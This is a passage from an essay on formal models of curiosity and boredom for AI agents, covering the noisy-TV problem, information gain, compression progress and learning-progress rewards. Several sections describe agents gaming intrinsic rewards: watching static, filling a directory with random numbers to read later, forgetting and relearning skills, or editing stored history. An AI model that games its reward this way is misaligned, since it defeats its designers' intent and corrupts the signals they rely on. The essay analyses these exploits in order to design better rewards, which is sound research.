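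Human judgments may work in a related way. Hahn, Chater and Richardson (2003), in *Similarity as transformation*, propose that people find two things similar when they can easily transform their mental representation of one into that of the other. They report three experiments in which ease of transformation strongly influenced judged similarity. A short recipe for turning x into y is also a short description of y for someone who has x. Its length depends on which steps are available. Recoloring a game level takes one step if "shift every color" is available, and thousands if each pixel must be changed separately. Choosing the available steps is another way of weighting features. Training a language model also weights features, and some researchers use such models to judge whether a new task is interestingly different.

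### Other minds' boredom

People do not all use the same weights. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay could watch *King Kong* again and again, partly because there was always a new detail to notice. Another replied that if "novelty" covers rewatching the same film, we may need a different word.

Yudkowsky imagines an alien civilization whose members need only a slightly different shade of pixel to keep from being bored. They might play one video game forever and find it new each time, while to us most of their civilization would be doing the same thing over and over. An AI whose designers let too small a difference count as new would repeat itself in the same way while recording every experience as new.

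Aliens who counted far more activities as the same than we do might study one day of one human's life and see no reason to study other humans. Their civilization would seem needlessly chaotic to us, because they would never play the same game long enough to get good at it.

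## Surprise and information gain as signals

An agent might avoid comparing activities altogether by watching its own predictor instead. The simplest signal it could use is surprisal, so that the agent earns more the less its predictor expected what happened. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, trace the idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed in 1991 that an agent should earn reward in proportion to its prediction error. (Squared error and surprisal are the same thing, up to a constant and a scale factor, if the predictor expects its errors to follow a bell curve of fixed width.)

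Rewarding surprisal discourages repetition quite well. Once the predictor has learned a game level, the agent gets almost no reward for replaying it and does better by going somewhere else. Changing the shade of the pixels doesn't increase the reward if the predictor can anticipate the change.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this signal alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, without rewarding them for the score. One version still scored higher than an agent acting at random in 75% of the Atari games. In *Breakout*, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the remaining bricks form more complicated patterns as the game goes on, so the curious agent kept hitting them. It also tried to stay alive, because running out of lives brought back the full wall, which it had seen many times. Burda and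 colleagues suggest that game designers are good at leading players from one new thing to the next, so an agent that seeks novelty also makes progress. In a few games, such as *Atlantis*, the curious agent scored lower than the random one.

### The noisy television

Suppose the agent is in a building with a television showing static, where each of 10,000 pixels turns black or white at random in every frame. At first, both the corridors and the screen are surprising. As the agent walks around, its predictor learns the corridors, and their surprisal falls to almost nothing. But the best possible prediction for the static is 50% for each pixel, so its surprisal stays at 10,000 bits per frame however long the agent watches. Eventually the screen gives more reward than anywhere else in the building, and the agent stays in front of it. Further learning makes this worse, because it lowers the reward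 everywhere except at the screen.

This is the noisy-TV problem. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, define it by splitting the agent's next observation o′ into two parts:

o′ = g(s′, a) + ε

Here s′ is the state the agent arrives in, a is the action it took, g is a function it can learn, and ε is noise that has nothing to do with how the environment works. If the noise averages zero and the agent predicts ô, its expected squared error is

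‖g(s′, a) − ô‖² + E‖ε‖²

Learning can bring the part with g down to zero, but the part with ε stays.

Hou and colleagues distinguish a television that is already on from one the agent can switch on with a remote control. The remote lets the agent produce noise at any time, without walking to a particular room. It also weakens a defense from the previous section, in which Henaff and colleagues trained features to reveal the agent's own actions. Static from a television that is already on contains no information about those actions, so the features can leave it out. If the agent holds the remote, the picture shows whether it pressed a button, so training encourages the features to keep some of it.

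Burda and colleagues, who also used features of this kind, gave an agent in a virtual maze control of a television. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) describes the result as an agent that stopped moving and switched channels forever. Burda and colleagues themselves reported a milder effect, in which the television drastically slowed learning but agents sometimes recovered in long runs.

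Later experiments showed the same weakness. In *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the television came on whenever the agent chose an action called "done". An agent that sought prediction error visited far fewer states than it did without the television. Another agent, whose reward subtracted an estimate of the noise, was almost unaffected.

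*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) tested Random Network Distillation, a method that rewards an agent when one network fails to match the output of another, fixed network. The fixed network is deterministic, so the agent could in principle learn its output for any given picture, but the television's static keeps producing new pictures. The agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the television as a goal-directed agent did. It also visited 91% of all possible states, compared with 36% for the goal-directed agent, which would normally suggest better exploration. But the television had added many of those states, and visiting them taught the agent nothing about reaching its goal. Success fell by only about 11% for this agent and 8% for the goal-directed one.

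### Uncertainty that data can remove

A predictor can be wrong because it has not learned enough or because there is nothing to learn. Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more data would remove it and aleatoric if no amount of data would. An agent that could tell them apart could ignore the aleatoric part. Bhaskara and Wang do this by subtracting a noise floor, the average error that a fully trained predictor would still make, from the current error and using the difference as the reward. When the agent watches static, its error soon equals the floor and the reward disappears.

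The agent doesn't know the error floor until it has trained its predictor. A new predictor is about equally bad at the orderly rule 54 and at coin flips, so the agent can't tell them apart from a single large error. It could update the predictor on the observation and measure the error again, but that gives only one noisy sample, and much of the remaining error would come from the predictor's lack of training rather than from noise. Hou and colleagues say that most methods need either strong assumptions about the environment or massive amounts of data before they filter out noise reliably, and noise dominates the exploration until then.

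Bhaskara and Wang train another network, the critic, to estimate the floor. The critic only has to learn how hard each situation is to predict, which they argue is easier than learning what will happen there. In a small grid world that mixed learnable events with random ones, their agent learned a more accurate predictor than agents that sought out either prediction error or states they had rarely visited.

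But the floor depends on the predictor as well as the world. Bhaskara and Wang point out that the floor for a network of limited size includes whatever that network cannot learn. Rule 30 would count as noise for the models that Finzi and colleagues trained. Bhaskara and Wang regard this as an efficient use of a small network, which seems fair, but it would be a drawback in an agent meant to keep working on problems that look hopeless at first.

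### Information gain and the coin

Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs, not how large its error was. The agent starts with a probability for each hypothesis t, called the prior, and updates it after the observation to get the posterior. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, define the gain as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior:

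KL(posterior ‖ prior) = Σ posterior(t) log (posterior(t) / prior(t))

It is zero if the beliefs stay the same, however surprising the observation was.

Take again the coin whose bias b, the probability of heads, could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. The prior is a flat curve of height 1. After one head, the posterior is a sloping line of height 2b, because the agent now thinks high values of b more likely and low values less likely. With an integral in place of the sum, the information gain is

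∫₀¹ 2b log₂(2b) db = 1 − 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.28 bits

A tail would have given the same amount of information. The surprisal of the toss was one bit, of which about 0.28 bits were information about the coin and the other 0.72 bits were due to chance.

The next table continues the example, with half of all tosses so far landing heads.

| Tosses so far | Surprisal of the next toss (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
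|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.007 |
| 162,328 | 1 | 0.0000044 |

An agent that seeks surprisal would value the last toss as much as the first, while one that seeks information gain would lose nearly all interest within a hundred tosses, which is much closer to how a person would react.

However, the gains from successive observations do not always add up. If the agent sees a head and then a tail, the head yields 0.28 bits and the tail 0.38, a total of 0.66. Yet its final beliefs are only 0.18 bits from where they started, because the tail undid much of what the head had suggested. Sun and colleagues show that gains add up only in expectation, when the agent is planning ahead. Information gain is therefore a reasonable basis for choosing what to do next, but summing the gains is a poor measure of what the agent has learned.

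### The knowledge-seeking agent

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines an idealized optimizer whose only objective is information gain. The agent has a list of hypotheses, each of which fully describes how the environment responds to actions, and these responses may be random. It gives each hypothesis ν a weight w(ν), its current probability that ν is true. For every available plan, it calculates how the possible observations would change these weights, and it chooses the plan with the largest expected information gain.

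The agent's overall probability for an observation e is the weighted average ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e), where ν(e) is the probability of e under hypothesis ν. For any action,

entropy of ξ = expected information gain + Σ w(ν) × entropy of ν

The sum on the right is the randomness that would remain if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. An agent that seeks surprisal maximizes the whole entropy of ξ, while the knowledge-seeking agent maximizes only the expected gain. For the first coin toss, the equation is 1 = 0.28 + 0.72.

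Suppose one button lights a lamp that is red if one hypothesis is true and green if another is, and the two hypotheses are equally likely. Another button displays a random number from 1 to 1,024, whichever hypothesis is true. Both agents value the lamp at one bit. The surprisal-seeking agent values the number at ten bits, while the knowledge-seeking agent values it at zero.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that seeking surprise and seeking information gain coincide if no hypothesis involves chance. Laurent Orseau's 2011 agent worked only in environments without chance. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he said the agent might stare at a detuned television forever.

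Orseau and colleagues proved that the 2013 agent does not treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict even the results of actions it does not take. It also avoids traps that it could never leave. An agent whose only goal was to predict its own future might enter a trap where every action had the same result, because it could then predict perfectly. The knowledge-seeking agent assigns no value to this, because it would have nothing more to learn there.

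Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested approximations of surprisal-seeking agents and a knowledge-seeking agent in small mazes. Each maze contained a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time. In one version, the agents knew everything except the dispenser's location. The surprisal-seeking agents stayed at the dispenser after finding it, because its rewards were the only unpredictable events left. The knowledge-seeking agent had nothing left to learn after finding it, so all actions were equally good and it wandered at random.

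The theory makes the strong assumption that the true environment is on the agent's list. Orseau and colleagues made this list as long as they could by including every environment that a program can simulate, whether or not it involves chance, and gave more weight to environments with shorter programs. No ordinary program can carry out the resulting calculation, but *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) shows that one could approach a nearly optimal policy through a series of guesses. The guesses eventually stop changing, but the program cannot detect when they have.

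Because the ideal agent has unlimited computing power, it also can't learn anything by working out the consequences of what it already knows. If it knows how a Rubik's Cube is built, it already knows about parity and would gain nothing from solving the Cube. By this measure, nothing can be learned from mathematics, which is an odd result for a test of insight, given that most of Yudkowsky's examples are mathematical.

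### Repetition still pays a little

The gain in the table is still not zero at toss 162,329. Aslanides and colleagues saw the same thing in a maze where the knowledge-seeking agent kept a separate estimate for each tile. By step 440, the agent had discovered more than 90% of the maze and was still gaining information from tiles it had already visited.

The total possible information gain depends on the hypotheses. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) proves, for a related agent, that the sum of its expected gains cannot exceed the entropy of its prior. If a coin is either fair or two-headed, with equal probability, there is only one bit to learn. If the bias can be any number, the total has no limit, but it grows slowly. Sun and colleagues show that the total from T tosses grows like log T. A million tosses yield about nine bits, and each further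 bit requires quadrupling the number of tosses.

An agent could ignore gains below a threshold, which is one of the things missing from Yudkowsky's criterion. BayesExp, a design that Aslanides and colleagues describe, explores only while the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold, and otherwise pursues ordinary reward. With a fixed threshold of 0.001 bits per toss, the coin would become boring after about 720 tosses. (The threshold in BayesExp shrinks over time, so that agent might come back to the coin now and then.)

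But a threshold does not stop the agent from switching to another coin. If each coin has its own unknown bias, the first toss of each gives 0.28 bits of information, so an agent with enough coins could toss each one once and never get bored. Peer's table legs would have the same effect, because each has its own exact weight for him to measure.

### A directory of random numbers

Some sources yield much more information than coins. One example is an endless telephone directory in which every entry is a ten-digit number that someone picked at random and that never changes. Unlike static, the directory is learnable, because an agent that has read an entry can predict it perfectly from then on. If all numbers were equally likely beforehand, each entry yields log₂ 10¹⁰, or about 33 bits. The ten-thousandth entry yields as much information as the first, and no entry helps the agent predict the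 next.

By contrast, an agent watching rule 110 can gain at most eight bits by finding out which rule it is, because there are only 256 rules of the same kind. A single telephone number provides four times as much information. An optimizer that maximized information gain would start with the telephone directory and might never study the automaton.

Longer numbers would be better still. Sun and colleagues describe an endless row of slot machines in which machine n has n possible outcomes. The first pull of machine n yields a gain of about log n, so a machine far along the row is always worth more than one near the start. If new machines become available fast enough, even an agent that discounts the future expects an infinite total gain. They conclude that such totals make sense only if the environment's information content, or its growth rate, is limited. The designers of a powerful optimizer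 could not rely on that limit being low.

The optimizer might not have to find a directory, because it could have a random number generator fill the pages and not look at them until later. Orseau argued in the interview that an agent cannot fake knowledge as it can fake a reward, because it already knows whatever it would put into the environment. But the optimizer would not know what was on these pages until it read them.

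By the letter of Yudkowsky's criterion, someone who reads a telephone directory does learn something. One commenter on *Complex Novelty* saw little value in similar knowledge, and could not see how solving another random, irrelevant mathematical problem was better than making another table leg. Yudkowsky wanted an insight to make other problems easier, and a telephone number helps only with calling one person. Information gain does not capture this difference because it measures how many bits are learned, regardless of their use.

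The agent could instead describe the directory with a single hypothesis, that chance decides each number when someone first reads it and the number stays the same afterwards. This hypothesis makes the same predictions as the earlier description, since unread numbers are equally unpredictable and the agent knows the ones it has read. But with only one hypothesis, the agent never changes its mind about which is true, so its information gain is zero and the directory counts as noise. The agent of Orseau and colleagues would probably favor this description because its program is very short.

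The same trick works on the coin. An agent can start with a single formula that sets the probability of heads at (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2). Its predictions match those of the agent with the flat prior at every toss, but it never gains any information. Two agents can therefore predict equally well and improve equally fast, even though only one of them gains information. Designers who use information gain have to decide which unknowns count as hypotheses and which as chance, much as they had to decide which features count in a comparison. If they treat the directory as chance, they may have to treat the coastline of a particular island and much of history the same way.

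## Learning progress as a signal

An agent can avoid choosing between hypotheses and chance by directly measuring how much its predictions have improved. It predicts its past observations again with its current predictor and counts how many bits this saves compared with an earlier version of the predictor. The two agents with the coin would get the same count. Researchers call this kind of reward learning progress, or compression progress if it counts the bits saved by re-encoding stored observations.

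### Schmidhuber's theory

Schmidhuber (2008) recalls in *Driven by Compression Progress* that his first curious agents, in 1990, received reward for prediction error. This optimistically assumed that a predictor with a large error would improve. That assumption fails on noise, so in 1991 he began to reward the improvement instead.

In the full theory, the agent stores every observation and action and keeps looking for better ways to compress this history. Whenever it finds one, it earns a reward in proportion to the number of bits saved. It chooses the actions that it expects to bring the most reward. Storing everything may be feasible, since Schmidhuber calculates that half the capacity of a human brain could hold about 100,000 bits for every second of a long life, enough for a film of reasonable quality.

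He also uses the theory to define beauty and interestingness. The fewer bits an observer needs to encode something, the more beautiful it is to that observer. (The paper calls beauty "proportional to the number of bits", but in all its examples fewer bits mean more beauty.) A face close to the average of those the observer has seen needs few bits, because only its differences from the average have to be recorded. Interestingness is the rate at which beauty grows, I = ∂B/∂t. A song someone has just heard ten times in a row may still be beautiful, but it is no longer interesting, because the listener's encoding has stopped getting shorter.

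The paper's appendix gives the reward for an agent that acts in separate time steps:

r(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1))

Here h(≤t+1) is the whole history up to time t+1, p(t) and p(t+1) are the old and new compressors, and C is the number of bits the history takes when encoded. Both compressors must encode the same history. Otherwise, if an agent walked from a screen of static into a familiar corridor, its surprisal would drop from 10,000 bits per frame to almost nothing, and the walk would count as a discovery.

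Over a lifetime, the rewards add up in a simple way. Each new observation lengthens the encoded history by its surprisal, and each improvement shortens it again, so

total reward = bits the observations cost when they were new − bits they cost now

The second figure includes any growth in the compressor's size. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) points out that a measure without this term ignores the danger that the predictor just stores the whole history.

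A dark room and white noise therefore both score zero. Once the agent has noticed that the room is dark, each further hour costs almost nothing when new and almost nothing later. A frame of static costs 10,000 bits when new and still costs 10,000 bits however long the agent studies it. The directory of random telephone numbers scores zero too, because each entry costs 33 bits when new, and memorizing it adds the same 33 bits to the compressor. By contrast, a long run of rule 110 costs many bits before the agent finds the rule and almost none afterwards. (The total can still be inflated without noise, for instance by encrypting a simple message and revealing the key later.)

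Under the theory, thinking also earns reward, whereas the ideal knowledge-seeking agent gained nothing from it. Someone who has recorded a hundred failed attempts to swap two pieces of a Rubik's Cube can work out parity without touching the Cube again, and then store the record in fewer bits. In one version of the theory, C also includes the logarithm of the compressor's running time, so halving the time is worth one bit. A mathematical shortcut that made the compressor 1,024 times faster would earn ten bits, even if it led to no new predictions.

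### When boredom should set in

The next table gives invented losses, in bits per observation, for three activities. After each session, the agent tests its predictor on a fixed set of recordings that it never trains on, so memorizing its training data cannot help. The reward for a session is the drop in loss since the previous session.

| Activity | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Rewards for sessions 2, 3 and 4 |
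|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered craft | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Static | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0, 0, 0 |
| New puzzle | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2, 1, 0.5 |

An agent that seeks learning progress would be drawn only to the puzzle, whereas one that sought surprisal would watch the static and one that avoided surprisal would stay with the craft.

Each reward for the puzzle is half the previous one. If this continues, session 5 will bring 0.25 bits, and all sessions from the fifth onward will bring a total of 0.5 bits as the loss approaches 2. When the agent should get bored depends on what else it could do. If it has only the craft and the static, it should never leave the puzzle, because any reward is better than none. If another puzzle offers 0.8 bits per session, it should switch after session 3, since session 4 will bring only 0.5. If each session carries a penalty of 0.3 bits for effort, it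 should stop after session 4. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026), a research program that adopts Schmidhuber's kind of reward, also combines it with penalties.

An agent that expected each reward to equal the last would get bored too late. The reward in session 3 was a full bit, so the agent would stay for session 4 and notice the decline only afterwards.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

Testing a compressor on a whole lifetime of observations takes longer as the lifetime goes on. Schmidhuber says that practical systems had therefore used only parts of the history. Hou and colleagues propose Learning Progress Monitoring as a remedy for the noisy-TV problem. It avoids retesting by training a second network to estimate how large the errors used to be.

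The first network, the dynamics model, predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. Its error is the logarithm of the mean squared difference between the prediction and what the agent then sees. The agent saves these errors in a queue of fixed length. At regular intervals, it trains the dynamics model on its stored observations. It also trains the second network, the error model, on the queue, so that this network learns what error the previous dynamics model would have made in a given situation. The reward is

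r = error expected of the previous model − error of the current model

and it stays at zero until the queue is full.

When the agent watches static, the error model learns to predict a large error and the current model makes one, so the reward, which is the predicted error minus the actual error, averages zero. In a well-known corridor, both errors are small. The reward is positive where the latest training has helped. Unlike Schmidhuber's agent, this one does not test both models on the same observation, so an unusually noisy frame brings a negative reward and an unusually quiet one brings a positive reward.

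Hou and colleagues prove two theorems about an idealized version of this reward. The reward r is at least IG/c, where IG is the information gain and c is a positive constant, and it is zero if the agent gains no information. Under a further condition, a zero reward also means that the agent gained none. The proof assumes that the probability of the data depends on the network's parameters only through the mean squared error. It uses a logarithmic form of this dependence in place of the exact formula for independent, bell-shaped noise. It also assumes that the updated network fits the data at least as well as networks drawn from the updated beliefs do on average.

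Their other theorem shows why the method needs an average. If the agent compared its current network with a single earlier one, the reward could be negative even though the agent had gained information. Averaging over all the networks it previously considered possible prevents this.

I think these results are weaker than they sound. Hou and colleagues call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but the inequality only gives an upper bound on the gain. The agent may have learned less from an experience with a higher reward than from one with a lower reward. The theorem also averages over possible networks, while the error model averages over the recent errors of the one network the agent had. The case for the method therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

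The simplest experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 was always followed by the same picture, and a picture of a 1 by a random picture of a digit from 2 to 9. The rewards from Learning Progress Monitoring fell to zero for both after about 150 steps. AMA, a method that subtracts an estimate of the noise, took about 400 steps and gave the two cases different rewards in the meantime. EDT, which rewards an agent for getting far from the states it has already visited in an episode, kept giving higher rewards for the random pictures.

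In a 3D maze with 2,176 places, the new method reached 1,434 when one wall showed static and 1,340 when standing idle replaced the view with a random photograph, more than any other method in both cases. Without noise, EDT did slightly better, reaching 1,276 places against about 1,269.

In a test with a simulated car, the older methods had a larger advantage when there was no noise. Learning Progress Monitoring covered 76.5% of the possible states, while a method that rewards disagreement among several predictors covered 91.2%. When the agent could trigger random observations, Learning Progress Monitoring fell to 67.0% and the disagreement method to 61.0%. A method based on features of the agent's own actions fell from 90.9% to 12.8%, which is what one would expect if such features fail when the agent's actions control the noise.

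On Atari games, Learning Progress Monitoring had the best score in four of six comparisons. Adding noise lowered its score by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up'n Down*, and raised it by 0.3% in *Ms. Pac-Man*. The method that scored best in *Space Invaders* without noise dropped to zero with it. Rewarding progress seems to protect well against noise, but without noise, simpler signals can guide exploration as well or better.

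### Whether people follow progress

While learning to juggle three balls, Schmidhuber noticed in the mirror that he grinned whenever he made progress. He admitted that this evidence was anecdotal and suggested controlled experiments that ask people whether they enjoy themselves most when their predictions improve fastest.

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, studied what people choose rather than what they enjoy. They analyzed data from 382 of the 400 people they recruited online. After some practice, each participant made 250 choices among four families of cartoon monsters. After each choice, they guessed which of two foods a monster from that family liked, and learned whether they were right. In the easiest family, one visible feature determined the food. In another, one feature still determined the food, but an irrelevant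 feature also varied. In the third, the food depended on two features together, and in the last it was random.

The researchers told 196 participants to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test, and let the other 186 choose freely. The people expecting a test spent 37% of their choices on the random family, compared with 23% in the other group. Being told to learn apparently drew them to the family with nothing to learn, perhaps because they took their many mistakes as a sign that they needed more practice.

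Ten and colleagues then fitted a formula to each person's choices, in which a family's appeal depended on the person's recent success rate with it and on how that rate was changing. This formula was the best of those they compared for 71% of the people expecting a test and 74% of the others. Among participants whose choices mainly followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly chose the families where they made the most mistakes.

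This is good evidence that some people track their progress, but it doesn't show that people generally seek it. The average weight on progress was close to zero in both groups (0.08 and 0.06, with standard deviations of about 0.64). Many participants must have been indifferent to progress or avoided it. A formula that includes progress can also describe people who avoid it.

Other experiments found clearer preferences. Poli, Meyer and colleagues report in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* that adults were more likely to stay in an environment while they were making more progress there. When they moved on, expected progress and how new a place looked both influenced where they went. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) found the same two preferences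 in 102 four-year-olds playing a hiding game on a touchscreen. In both studies, novelty attracted people independently of learning progress, so human curiosity is probably not driven by progress alone.

### An explicit boredom signal

In the models so far, boredom is just the absence of reward. *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (Yu, Chang and Kanai, 2019) gives an agent a separate model that gets bored, and compares the arrangement to a child throwing a ball for a dog. The child stands for a model that predicts the result of each action, and the dog for another model that has to predict the result without knowing which action the agent will take. As the dog gets used to the child's throws, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions shrinks. The agent's reward is the amount by which it shrinks, so once the dog can anticipate every usual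 throw, the child has to invent new ones.

In Yu and colleagues' tests, agents with this signal consistently learned better models of their surroundings than other curious agents. But the signal measures how familiar the agent's habits are, not how well it understands the world. An agent that always did the same thing in some place could be bored there even if it still predicted outcomes badly.

### Progress comes after the effort

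An agent choosing its next action needs to know how much progress it will make, but it can only measure the progress it has already made. Schmidhuber answers with an example in which every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains white noise. After opening a few boxes, the agent can learn to open the next red one. This works if the agent can see a difference between the promising boxes and the others.

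When tasks are described in words, the descriptions can be used to estimate progress on related tasks together. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to act in a text-based world with 25,000 goals, such as picking up an object or growing a plant, four fifths of which were impossible. MAGELLAN uses the language model to estimate the agent's chance of success at every goal, both now and at an earlier point in training, and the agent favors goals for which the two estimates differ most. Because similar descriptions get similar estimates, practice on one goal also changes the estimates for related goals. On goals the agent had never tried, the estimates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately.

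The agent reached at least 90% success in every category of goal, which no other method did without expert-defined groups of goals. But at one point in training, it had mastered the easy goals and was making no progress on the others, so its estimates of learning progress could not help it choose what to practice next. A method with expert-defined groups was faster at finding new goals it could learn in this situation, because the experts had put all the impossible goals into a single group.

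Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) point out in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* that past progress cannot help an agent choose among tasks on which it has made none. They also show that choosing the task on which the agent is improving fastest is the best policy if all tasks matter equally, practicing one does not affect the others, and practice now does not change how much the agent can learn later. An insight usually breaks the last two conditions because it helps with other problems and makes later ones easier to learn.

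They therefore asked a language model, before training began, which tasks would help with which others and when each would become learnable. The learner was a separate agent in Craftax, a game of exploring, gathering and building. Using this advice, it reached a dungeon in 44% of attempts, collected 64 pieces of wood in 17% and placed a furnace in 79%. With past progress alone, the figures were 2%, 0% and 0%. Most of the gain came from knowing what a task would lead to, which the method based only on past progress could not take into account. The advice helped much less when all 256 tasks mattered equally, and an agent that could not reuse skills learned for other goals ended up about equally good with or without the advice.

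Other systems invent their own tasks. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes one model that writes problems and another that tries to solve them. The writer earns reward if learning from the solver's correct answers would change the solver in the same direction as learning from a set of reference problems. This estimates progress before the solver trains on the new problems, but the reference problems determine what counts as progress. *SPELL* (2025) describes another system, R-Zero, in which the writer instead earns reward when the solver is uncertain. In principle, the writer could earn high reward by asking for the result of a coin toss, which the solver cannot learn to predict.

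People also seem to become curious partly because they expect to learn something, according to earlier findings cited in *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity*. The paper itself reports that the effort they expect to spend doesn't affect their curiosity. If so, people differ from an efficient learner, which would subtract the expected effort from the expected learning.

### Plateaus

Suppose the table had another row for a problem that requires a single insight, with losses of 6, 6, 6, 6 and then 1. After four sessions, its rewards are 0, 0 and 0, the same as for static. An agent that relied on these rewards would give up on the problem just before the fifth session, when the reward would be five bits.

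Schmidhuber found the simple geometry behind two of his drawings "after hundreds of frustrating failed attempts". Most of those attempts presumably scored low on his own measure of learning progress.

In the theory, the agent is supposed to maximize expected future reward, not current reward, so it might persist through a plateau if it has seen earlier ones end. But it needs a reason to expect this one to end, and no general procedure can always provide such a reason, just as no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity.

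In practice, designers make agents spend part of their time on tasks chosen at random. Gaven and colleagues never let this share fall below 20%. Random choices occasionally bring an agent back to a problem it abandoned, but they are unlikely to produce hundreds of attempts at the same problem.

A learner can cause its own plateau. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) describes teams of AI agents that search for better solutions to four optimization tasks. After their scores leveled off, some teams continued in the same session, while others forgot it and carried on. In 32 of 36 cases, a team that forgot found a new best solution within the next round. The gains usually shrank with each round. On one task, they fell from 11.2% after the first forgetting to 1.7% after the third. These agents were searching for solutions, not learning to predict, but an agent that took its first plateau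 as proof that nothing was left to find would have been wrong in most cases.

### Forgetting and relearning

Some measures of learning progress reward an agent for relearning what it forgot. Suppose its loss on a skill rises from 2 bits to 4 while it works on something else, then returns to 2 when it practices the skill again. Schmidhuber's formula gives rewards of −2 and then +2, which sum to zero. If a designer changes the formula to ignore negative progress, the agent earns 2 bits. If the designer takes the absolute value of progress instead, it earns 4. With either change, an agent could keep earning reward forever by alternating between two skills, forgetting each one while it relearned the other.

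There are still good reasons to use absolute values. *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) argues that when errors increase, either the task has changed or the agent is forgetting, and the agent should practice in both cases. It cites an experiment where people made exploratory choices 5% of the time while a task was stable and 40% of the time a few trials after it changed. MAGELLAN and the Craftax agent both use absolute values.

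Forgetting also happens without any incentive. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) explains how language models lose the ability to solve problems they have mastered during a common form of training. The model tries each problem several times and learns from the difference between its good and bad attempts. If it solves a problem every time, there is no difference to learn from, so nothing reinforces the solution while training on other problems keeps changing the network. Reviewing the problem helps once the model has started to fail at it again.

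Under Schmidhuber's formula, an agent could gain reward by forgetting what it has learned and relearning it, unless the agent keeps its whole history and keeps testing itself on that history. If it erased the history along with the knowledge, it could be rewarded again for relearning every old lesson. The rule to store everything prevents this, as long as the agent cannot edit its own storage.

### How the verdict depends on the learner

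Schmidhuber suggests that Schönberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop because most people find its structure harder to hear, and that listeners who have studied its principles tend to like it more. This dependence on what the listener already knows is desirable in a test for complex novelty.

The reward for learning progress also depends on how the agent learns. The digits of π look random to a predictor that only collects statistics, although a short program produces all of them. Such a predictor would make no progress on π and would earn no more reward from it than from static, while an agent that searched through programs might find the short one and make a lot of progress. A reward of zero can therefore mean either that there is nothing to learn or that this agent cannot learn what is there.

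The choice of formula also matters. Chartouny and colleagues note that researchers have measured progress in prediction errors, success rates and the precision of the agent's model, and that no formula is standard. Learning Progress Monitoring uses the logarithm of the error, so cutting an error from 0.02 to 0.01 gives the same reward as cutting it from 8 to 4. With plain differences, the second improvement gives 400 times as much reward as the first. If Peer kept halving the errors in his table legs, the logarithm would give him the same reward each time, but plain differences would give him less each time and he would soon be bored.

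## Measuring structure in the object: logical depth and sophistication

With learning progress, whether π counts as noise depends on how the agent learns. Designers who want the same answer for all agents could score the object itself. Kolmogorov complexity does this, but it gives coin flips the highest scores and scores the output of rule 110 about as low as 0101…. The two main proposed fixes are logical depth, which is the time a short program needs to output the string, and sophistication, which is the length of the part of the shortest description that states the string's structure.

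### Running time as a record of history

Charles Bennett of IBM based logical depth on an analogy with science. A program that outputs a string is like a theory that explains an observation, and the shortest program is the most plausible theory because it assumes the least. That program's running time is then the length of the string's most plausible history. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett calls a fossil deep because it is plausible only as the result of a long evolution. An old rock can be shallow if a computer can quickly reproduce its aging.

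The running time of the single shortest program is too unstable to use. Suppose the shortest program for a million-bit string runs for a century, but is only five bits shorter than a program that contains the string and prints it at once. The evidence for the century of computation is then no better than the evidence that a coin is unfair after five tails in a row. The definition therefore includes an allowance of c bits:

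depth_c(x) = min { time(p) : p outputs x and |p| ≤ K(x) + c }

where |p| is the length of the program p. With an allowance of five bits or more, the string in the example is shallow. Bennett's own definition is slightly different. He imagines a computer that runs random programs, and calls a string t deep with b bits of confidence if fewer than one in 2^b of the runs that output it finish within t steps.

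In the discussion after his talk, Bennett said that strings should be longer than a few thousand bits, because the choice of computer matters too much for shorter ones. This section therefore uses million-bit versions of the three strings from earlier. A simple loop prints 0101… almost at once. The coin flips have no program much shorter than one that contains them all, and that program only has to copy them out. Both strings are therefore shallow, as they should be.

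The automaton string is shallow too, because a program can print a million cells with about a million rule-table lookups. A single late row is a better candidate for depth, since simulating the automaton up to row 1,000 takes about 500,000 lookups and yields only 1,000 bits of output. Even that row is deep only if no equally short program can compute it much faster by skipping earlier rows.

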